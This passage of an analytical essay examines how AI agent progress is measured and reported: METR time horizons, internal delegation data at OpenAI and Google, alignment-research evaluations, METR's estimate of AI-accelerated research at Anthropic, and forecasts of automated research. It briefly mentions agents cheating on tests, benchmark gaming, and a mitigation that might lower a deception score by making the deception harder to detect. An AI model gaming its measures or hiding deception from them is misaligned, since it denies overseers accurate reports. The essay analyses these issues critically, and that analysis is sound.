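In November, Naam compared the companies' data with forecasts and arrived at a similar 80% horizon. Naam estimated that the best models' benchmark-based horizon on September 1 was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 177 times the one inside Google. Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Google's data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google published to describe the model and its test results.

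Two companies with different models and record-keeping thus got nearly the same result. When a researcher delegates a task that would take a person 15 minutes, the agent fails to finish it alone about one time in five. That is a surprisingly short task for agents that can rebuild a 16,000-line program.

The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of five months, which is only somewhat longer than the 3.6 months METR estimated for its own tasks. The 80% horizon hardly grew. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, and concluded that the gap between forecasts and real work was widening.

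The 80% trend in the table is fragile, however, because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had succeeded at 15% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the implied 80% horizon for March would have been under 6 minutes, and it would have nearly tripled by October. Success rates on tasks that take people 5 to 30 minutes would be much better evidence.

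### Naam's case against the forecasts

Naam argues more broadly that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. METR has not measured every recent model, so Naam estimated the missing time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number and roughly predicts the horizon METR would measure. Naam then compared these estimates and the *AI 2027* scenario's predictions with the horizons inside the two companies.

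| Source of the 80% horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI estimate for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI estimate for the best model on September 1 | 133 | 177 |

The first row is the fairest test of the benchmarks, because both sides of the comparison concern the same model. The third row compares what one model did at work with what a possibly stronger model might do on a test. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work and to selection, since benchmark designers favor tasks that a program can mark right or wrong.

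Naam lists three replies from critics, one of which is that ECI may be the wrong measure. The 26.7-hour estimate does look too high. If the best model's success rate fell with task length as gradually as GPT-5's did, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of about 142 hours, or three and a half work weeks. METR's November results, as Faisal reported them, put the best models at about one work week.

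With the same slope, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of 7.5 hours. That is 37 times the 12 minutes inside OpenAI, so a gap as large as the one in the first row remains without ECI. This is an estimate, because METR's task suite has changed and the slope comes from an older model. Errors in the human times are unlikely to close the gap, since even the large systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered would change horizons only by a factor of 2.3.

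Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, Anthropic's agents would have to be a year and a half ahead of OpenAI's to explain the gap. A lead that large is unlikely because the companies' public models have very similar scores on most coding benchmarks, though unreleased models could differ more.

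Anthropic's own data can't settle the matter. The company estimates that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. According to The Rundown AI, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings came from Claude itself. The estimate is a share of work, not a success rate, so it can't be converted into a time horizon. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also had METR redact most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam calls that irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

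The remaining reply is that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make a program twice as fast when it is already close to the limit. METR repairs or removes broken tasks, but nobody cleans up a researcher's requests. If a share u of the tasks is impossible, the success rate on the possible ones is the measured rate divided by 1 − u. Applying this correction to October's rates changes the horizons as follows:

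| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 78 minutes |

This is a good objection to using 80% horizons for such data, because even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon if more than a fifth of its tasks were impossible. But it can explain only part of the gap. Agents succeeded at 79% of the monitoring tasks, so at most 21% of those were impossible. If about 20% of the tasks in other work were impossible too, correcting for them would raise the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.7, leaving a roughly 12-fold gap.

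A difference in how METR and OpenAI measure task length may matter more than any of these replies. METR counts the hours a skilled newcomer would need. OpenAI's estimates may be closer to the time needed by a researcher who already knows the code, though the company doesn't specify this. In METR's small comparison of insiders and newcomers, the newcomers needed roughly 80 extra minutes to become familiar with the code.

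At that rate, a task that takes an insider 12 minutes would take a newcomer about an hour and a half. If Naam used the same internal figure throughout, the benchmark-based horizon for the same OpenAI model is about 6.6 hours, only a little over four times as long. The 80 minutes come from a handful of tasks in one repository, so the calculation shows only that lack of context could account for most of the gap.

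Naam is therefore right that people shouldn't infer an agent's performance inside a company directly from METR's chart, but that doesn't make the chart wrong about the tasks it covers. The internal figures are a better guide to how much time agents save OpenAI's researchers, because those researchers already have the context and the time saved is their own.

### Judgment without quick feedback

Some delegated work is hard because nobody can tell quickly whether it is going well. Kinniment and colleagues included more such work in METR's November update. They found that agents succeeded somewhat less often on costlier tasks than on cheaper tasks of the same length, and showed weaker judgment than experts when feedback was slow or unclear. One would expect both results if agents rely on quick, clear checks to fix their mistakes.

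In one of METR's tasks, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. A good evaluation has to measure an ability that matters, be neither too easy nor too hard, and leave no way to score well by cheating. The designer can't tell whether it meets these criteria until they have built it and run several models on it, and researchers may not find out for months whether the results are informative.

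Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These claims are hard to reconcile, but both could be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being something its staff would use.

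In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the dataset Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which contains arguments that people have already rated. METR (2026) had used that dataset in September in a preliminary evaluation of Opus 5.5 before its release. That evaluation also included tasks such as a budget-limited version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

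These two tasks show that work can need judgment and still be automatically checkable. Once people have rated the arguments, a program can compare a model's scores with theirs in under a second. But a model that misjudges an argument gets no sign of the mistake while working, whereas in the speedrun the clock shows after each trial whether a change helped. The lack of feedback during the work therefore seems to matter more here than whether a program does the final grading.

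If developers trained models on rated arguments, scores might rise quickly, but it would be hard to know whether the models had learned to judge arguments or only to predict what these raters liked. Matt Putz, a contributor to the METR update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative evaluations, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

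In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers also criticized the agents' research judgment and the amount of "AI slop" (careless machine-made output). Poor judgment may not affect success rates at all, because an agent can successfully complete an experiment that was not worth running.

### Two results on alignment research

Two studies from August 2026 tested AI on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, and got very different results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models. The failures included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

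*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested the ability to choose research rather than carry it out. Models saw 92 pairs of safety research proposals and had to pick the one in each pair that experts had judged better. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

With only 92 pairs, 60% is weak evidence of any ability. It means about 55 correct choices, while random guessing would average 46 and would get at least 55 about one time in 26. When several models take the test, the best of them is more likely to score that high by luck. The evidence of a shortfall compared with people is much stronger, since someone with a true accuracy of 77% would almost never get as few as 55 pairs right.

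Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two of them scored near chance and one scored below it. One score somewhat below 50% is probably bad luck on a test this small. But models had improved greatly at coding and mathematics since August. If that progress had carried over to choosing research, at least one of the new models should have scored well above 60%.

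The test is limited because its correct answers are experts' opinions, and nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which worked. A model could disagree with the experts and be right, but scores near chance suggest that the models' preferences were mostly unrelated to the experts' rather than based on better insight.

The agents in the first study could do well without good taste because they could measure each failure. If a trial on a small model takes ten minutes, an agent can test a hundred ideas in 17 hours and keep the best, even if it can't predict which one that will be. If each trial takes three days on a large model, the same search takes most of a year, unless the trials run in parallel, which requires a very large computing budget. Someone then has to choose a few ideas in advance, which is the skill that *TASTE* measures.

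"Well-characterized" is therefore an important qualifier in the first study's title, because people had identified the ten failures and found ways to measure them before the agents started. A measure can also be incomplete. For example, a method might lower a model's score for deception partly by making the deception harder to detect, and an agent that sees only the score would count that as progress. The study is strong evidence that agents can improve a defined measure on small models, but much weaker evidence that they could decide which failures matter in a more capable model.

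Developing new models involves the same division of labor, and agents may be starting to contribute ideas to that work. The people OpenAI interviewed credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. An agent can contribute a valuable idea without being a good judge of ideas if people pick it out from the poor ones, and the interviews don't show how many poor ones Codex produced.

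## How to word the claim and what follows from it

Results on rebuilt programs, delegated research and proofs all come with many conditions, and a headline has room for only a few. It has to include the ones whose omission would lead readers to expect something false. Most of the others can go in the next sentence or a footnote.

### A procedure

A writer can fill in the general form of a claim with the system, its resources, the tasks, the success rate and the judge, as follows.

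1. Name the class of tasks by features that anyone could recognize before the agent runs. "Rebuilding an existing command-line program" meets this requirement, but "tasks that suit AI" does not.
2. Name the checker and its pass mark. If the agent cheated in some runs, explain how the judge counted them.
3. Give the length of the tasks and whose time it is. Ten hours for a skilled newcomer may be one hour for an insider, and an expert's guess is weaker than a timed attempt.
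4. Give the success rate with its interval. Without a count of the attempts, describe what happened and leave out the rate.
5. Give the model, scaffold, budget and date, and mention any human help during the run.
6. Add the main exclusions, meaning the conditions that readers would otherwise assume the test covered.

Of these details, the class of tasks and the treatment of cheating have each changed time horizons by a factor of about 20 or more, and a year of progress at the recent pace lengthens them about tenfold. The choice among reasonable statistical curves matters far less and can go in a footnote.

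Writers also need to choose which exclusions to state. They can leave out the obvious ones, but they should mention when a test didn't check whether a company would want to keep the code, because many readers would assume so on reading that an agent "completed" a program.

### Three headlines rewritten

4o4-ai's *MirrorCode evidence that AI can already do some weeks long coding tasks* is a short item about the benchmark's preliminary results. Its headline is better than most, because "some" and "coding" are both real limits. The results from June 2026 support a fuller version:

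In tests published in June 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt an existing open-source program of about 16,000 lines and passed all but one of 2,001 tests. It worked alone in a simple scaffold without internet access, and the run cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. The model's solve rate across the benchmark's 25 programs was 56%. The tests did not assess whether the code was easy to maintain.

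| Words | Keep or leave out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "existing" | keep | The agent could compare its program with the original, which is impossible for a new design |
| "open-source" | keep | The original code was probably in the training data |
| "all but one" | keep | Under the benchmark's own rule, one failed test means failure |
| "estimates" | keep | The 2 to 17 weeks are not a measured time |
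| "56%" | keep | One program says little about the other 24 |
| "with human help" | leave out | Nobody stepped in during the run |
| "from memory" | leave out | Agents also rebuilt programs that showed no sign of memorization |

Any claim that cites the 56% should include an interval. If the 25 programs were a random sample of such programs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 73%.

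The Rundown AI's headline on delegated research was "OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks." The word "tasks" is much too broad here. A narrower version would be:

> In October 2026, agents at OpenAI finished 46% of the tasks researchers delegated to them that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours, without anyone stepping in. These rates probably leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

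"Delegated" has to stay because the researchers chose what to hand over and presumably kept some work they expected agents to do badly. "Without anyone stepping in" is also necessary, since people intervened in many of the successful runs that OpenAI described in September. The writer can leave out "self-contained" and "graded by a program" because the work took place in the company's own code and often had no checker. The success rate is lower than on MirrorCode, but it covers more ordinary work.

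A pessimistic headline can be just as broad. Naam wrote that the most important charts in AI "are wrong." The data support the narrower claim that 80% time horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 to 41 times longer than those for work inside OpenAI and Google.

For mathematics, take an invented headline: "AI can now solve the hardest problems in mathematics." The Riemann proof supports this version:

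> In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic guided the company's AI, Claude, to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof checker confirmed every step. The cost and the number of failed attempts on comparable problems are unknown.

This version gives no success rate because there is no count of attempts, and no task length because nobody had completed the task before. The word "guided" is still needed. A writer could say "with no human input" only about the core of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm, and would have to attribute that claim to the company. Because the result was formally checked, the writer doesn't need "apparently" or "according to reviewers." The writer can also leave out the restriction to work that needs few new ideas, which Greenblatt's estimate for software required.

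### How a narrow claim can mislead

A precise and true claim can still mislead readers, for instance if someone chose the class of tasks after seeing the results. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 40 independent tasks, which come in eight kinds of five. It has an 81% chance of passing at least four of the five tasks of some kind by luck alone. If that kind happens to be database work, an announcement of "80% success on database tasks" would describe the run accurately but wouldn't help predict how the agent will do on new database tasks. The remedy is to choose the class first and then test the agent on new tasks.

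Greenblatt's class of easily checked software tasks was based partly on demonstrations that had already succeeded, so it needed new tests. MirrorCode supported the estimate, although Greenblatt already knew that strong results were coming. On ProgramBench, which has similar tasks, agents at first solved none of them. But the ProgramBench runs cost a few dollars each, while Greenblatt had assumed a budget close to the cost of a human, so the result doesn't refute the estimate but does show why the claim should state the budget.

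The test tasks may also resemble the tasks that developers use for training. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR had published descriptions of the tasks in HCAST, the largest part of its suite. Most HCAST tasks lasting roughly 1.5 to 3.5 hours were security contests or machine-learning exercises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks but none of the six two- to four-hour tasks, most of which were security contests. The essay explains this by saying that Anthropic may have been cautious about training a model in security.

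If that is right, a developer could have lengthened its model's horizon by training on security contests, without improving the model at any other two-hour task. There is no evidence that a company did this to raise its score, and companies have other reasons to train on such work. A METR employee replied that the exponential trend did not depend on the choice of curve, which answers another criticism in the essay but not the one about training. A writer can deal with the overlap by adding that developers train for tasks of this kind.

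Another common fault is reporting one success as if it were a rate, which the word "can" makes easy. If an agent has a 5% chance of solving a problem, 20 independent attempts will produce at least one success 64% of the time. A developer could then truthfully say that the agent "can solve" the problem. An agent would need to pass 14 randomly chosen tasks in a row to rule out a success rate below 80% with 95% confidence.

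Finally, a class can be too small to be useful. "Claude Opus 4.7 can rebuild gotree" is useful mainly to someone who wants gotree rebuilt. One way to test a class is to look for tasks that belong to it but were not in the experiment. "Documented command-line programs of up to 16,000 lines" includes many such tasks, so a reader can use a claim about that class to make predictions.

### Whether narrow wording understates progress

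One objection to such careful wording is that it makes AI look weaker than it is. Readers may remember the exclusions, assume progress will stop there, and be unprepared when it does not. Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how quickly a cautious number can become outdated.

When Cotra made the forecast on January 14, the longest 50% horizon METR had measured was about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Growth might have sped up, so she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

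By March 5, Cotra thought this guess was much too conservative. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Cotra now guessed that the horizon on similar tasks would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

The figure of about one work week (40 hours) that Faisal reported in November falls between her two forecasts, 0.7 doublings above the January median and 1.3 doublings below the March guess. If the figures are comparable, the March revision was further off than the original forecast. They may not be comparable, because METR changed its tasks and Faisal gives no success rate.

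The error in Cotra's January forecast came from the growth rate she assumed, not from its narrow wording. Because she had specified the task suite, the success rate and the date, she could tell within two months that the forecast was probably too low. A forecast that AI would soon "do much longer tasks" would have been consistent with any of these results.

The objection is stronger when people treat an exclusion as permanent. Before the 3-SAT result, for example, someone might have treated Greenblatt's limit to tasks that need few new ideas this way. An exclusion describes what a test left out on a certain date and isn't a forecast of what AI will be unable to do.

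Cautious wording can also understate a result. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from August. Anthropic's public risk report acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." A confidential version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Reporting an interval would have avoided the problem. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two.

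A narrow claim about AI autonomy can still be important. Finding security flaws in software, for example, involves mostly text, and an agent can often check its own work. It can give a program an unexpected input, see whether the program crashes, and adjust the input until it gains control of the program. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt reports trying agents on relatively well-defended targets and finding them quite good at this, partly because they know so much about the field.

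Even a low success rate at finding software flaws can be dangerous. An agent that succeeds on 5% of programs will find usable flaws in about 50 out of a thousand, and an attacker may need only one. Attacking a live system is harder, because the attacker may not have the code and defenders may notice failed attempts. Still, a claim limited to "self-contained, automatically checkable tasks" is not necessarily reassuring, because those tasks include finding usable flaws in software.

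### Greenblatt's case for shorter forecasts

Some AI research is also text-based and easy to check. This is one reason Greenblatt, in early 2026, raised the estimated probability of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. Recent models had also performed better than expected, and Greenblatt anticipated that companies would use much more computing power for training.

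Success on very large software tasks affected Greenblatt's forecast for four reasons. Greenblatt had not expected agents to manage such tasks yet, and took the surprise as evidence that AI in general was further along. Progress on these tasks also seemed to be faster than exponential already, which Greenblatt had expected to happen later. The importance of scaffolds suggested that existing models could do more than most users were getting from them. Finally, AI companies could apply the ability directly to their own research.

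How much that last point matters depends on the kind of work AI research involves. Greenblatt counted only some of it as easy to check without needing many new ideas:

| Research work | Easy and cheap to check? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a faster version of an experiment from a precise specification | yes | The agent can compare small runs with a slow version known to be correct |
| Building well-specified internal tools | yes | Ordinary tests can cover most requirements |
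| Improving prompts and scaffolds | yes, with a good benchmark | Each trial is cheap |
| Improving some applications of AI | yes | Progress often has a simple measure |
| Building tasks for training models | unclear | Flaws are hard to notice, and it is unclear how much harm they do |
| Collecting and processing data | unclear | It depends on what the data must be good for |
| Speeding up a full-scale training run | often no | Checking requires expensive experiments |
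| Choosing experiments and interpreting them | no | The work needs judgment |

The division is Greenblatt's, but some of the reasons in the last column are inferences. Greenblatt concludes that not much current AI research falls entirely within the easily checked class. Excellent performance on that class alone would therefore speed up research moderately before other work held it back.

A simple formula shows why. If agents do a share e of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research becomes

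1 / (1 − e)

times as fast. The speedup is 1.4 if agents take over 30% of the work, 2 if they take over half, and 10 if they take over 90%. The remaining work soon determines the pace.

But the formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If small experiments became almost free, researchers would run far more of them, and might use them to discover things they now find by other means. Greenblatt thinks progress would still accelerate massively, probably by a very different route from today's, if agents did easily checked tasks a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people but were no better at anything else.

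Greenblatt also gives evidence against short timelines. In small AI safety projects, agents completed relatively straightforward pieces of research that would take a person a day to a few weeks. Their biggest weakness was judgment, and Greenblatt often made up for it by having them do the project much more thoroughly, including a lot of low-value work. Greenblatt thought their judgment was improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks, and that at this pace AI was at least several years from using expensive experiments as efficiently as the best human researchers.

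But an AI can be useful without such judgment. Greenblatt points out that a lot of progress comes from fairly unexciting research, and that very fast engineers with mediocre judgment could speed it up considerably. People would still have to supply ideas and some of the judgment, but agents might work alone on large parts of a project, doing what would take people months.

METR (2026) found a similar contrast when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before deployment. Among METR's 38 hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. On a more open-ended research task, it focused on poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

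### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In November, METR published the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

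News reports quickly broadened the claim. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that Anthropic is developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago." That wording omits the qualifier "well-specified tasks" and could also be read as a different claim, that the company finishes new models in half the time.

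The public part of the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index including all developers' models | 1.4 |

METR suggests that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier models scored below their true ability, or because its models are less specialized for benchmarks than those of other companies. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to their upper limits. Gaining twice as many index points a year means twice the progress only if a point represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. This is an assumption of the index's statistical model, and no experiment can easily confirm it.

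METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If that share is right, AI alone has raised the rate by a factor of about 1.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. So even a researcher with recently shortened forecasts may have expected too little. However, outsiders can't check most of METR's reasons because Anthropic had them redacted.

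METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

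METR measured the results of people and AI working together, so none of this means that AI is doing the research alone. It found that AI still could not make contributions to the most important parts of training that were both highly significant and fully autonomous, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life." People could still be supplying nearly all the judgment while agents program and run experiments much faster.

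In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the speedup for individual researchers must be much larger than two. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She reasons that models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. If each originally contributed half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to contribute three times as much as before to double overall progress. If algorithms originally contributed two-thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.

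Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two are equally important:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × experimental compute).

If experimental compute does not speed up, labor has to increase by the square of the desired speedup, which gives a range of 4 to 9. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12. Those reports are weak evidence, since developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

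The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If algorithms originally contributed half of the progress, an overall speedup factor of 1.3 implies that labor increased 2.6-fold, while a factor of 3 implies a 25-fold increase, even before the adjustment for harder discoveries. METR considers both starting figures plausible. Tenfold is therefore a reasonable illustration, rather than a measurement, of how a modest overall speedup could require a large speedup for researchers.

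### The extra premises for automated research and jobs

Even if METR's estimate is right, the conclusion that AI will soon do all AI research also depends on the work that is hard to check. Either skill on checkable tasks must transfer to that work, or someone must find a way to make it checkable.

Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review considers the extent of such transfer the central question. There is some evidence that transfer occurs. Models have improved at designing evaluations, and success rates rose on tasks inside OpenAI, many of which had no ready checker. But the newest models still did no better than chance at choosing between research proposals, despite large gains in coding and mathematics. Greenblatt thought that judgment did not transfer well between fields. These results are compatible with some transfer, but not with every ability improving at the same rate.

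Making the work checkable might mean testing ideas on small models first. Agents could then get quick feedback on which research choices work, and developers could train them on the results. Greenblatt thinks training at the full cost of real research is generally impractical, but that skills from cheaper projects might transfer without much difficulty. The premise would then be that skills transfer from small projects to large ones. It would fail for any method that helps only large models, because a small test would show no benefit.

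Projects of a year or more may require less improvement than one would expect from the numbers, because people can usually divide such projects. Cotra argues that few tasks are inherently a year long, apart perhaps from a mathematician's work on one hard conjecture. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could divide a large project and others complete the parts. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough might itself be a two-month task. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, so she thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software.

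Predictions of an "intelligence explosion," in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it far surpasses people, need still more support. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates this from the automation of research. After METR's findings, Davidson expected automation considerably sooner but considered an explosion only moderately more likely. For progress to keep accelerating without more compute, better models must add enough research labor, that labor must produce more research without being held up too long by experiments, and the research must improve the models enough to repeat the cycle.

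Davidson thinks the evidence for the first link is now much stronger. For the second link, a twofold speedup rules out the view that labor is almost useless without more compute, but a compute shortage could still slow research later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. Davidson thinks the third link is only slightly stronger than before. Even without an explosion, he expects fully automated research to make AI progress two to three times faster.

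People often generalize from success on these tasks to jobs in general without stating the additional premises this requires. Witkin observed that posts sharing METR's chart commonly imply that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. For that to happen, agents would also have to acquire the knowledge that experienced employees have, work well with other people and produce results that clients accept. They would have to do this across most of a job, because an employer whose agents handle nine of ten duties still needs someone for the tenth. Many jobs outside knowledge work also require physical skill.

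Forecasters allow extra time for such work. In March, Greenblatt's median date for AI to contribute more than people to AI research was early 2031, but late 2034 for a much broader range of activities that includes manufacturing, construction and military operations. Cotra's dates were early 2030 and, for a broad category that excludes military conflict, mid-2032. METR's November findings may have moved these dates closer, but they give little evidence about how long the step from AI research to the broader activities will take.
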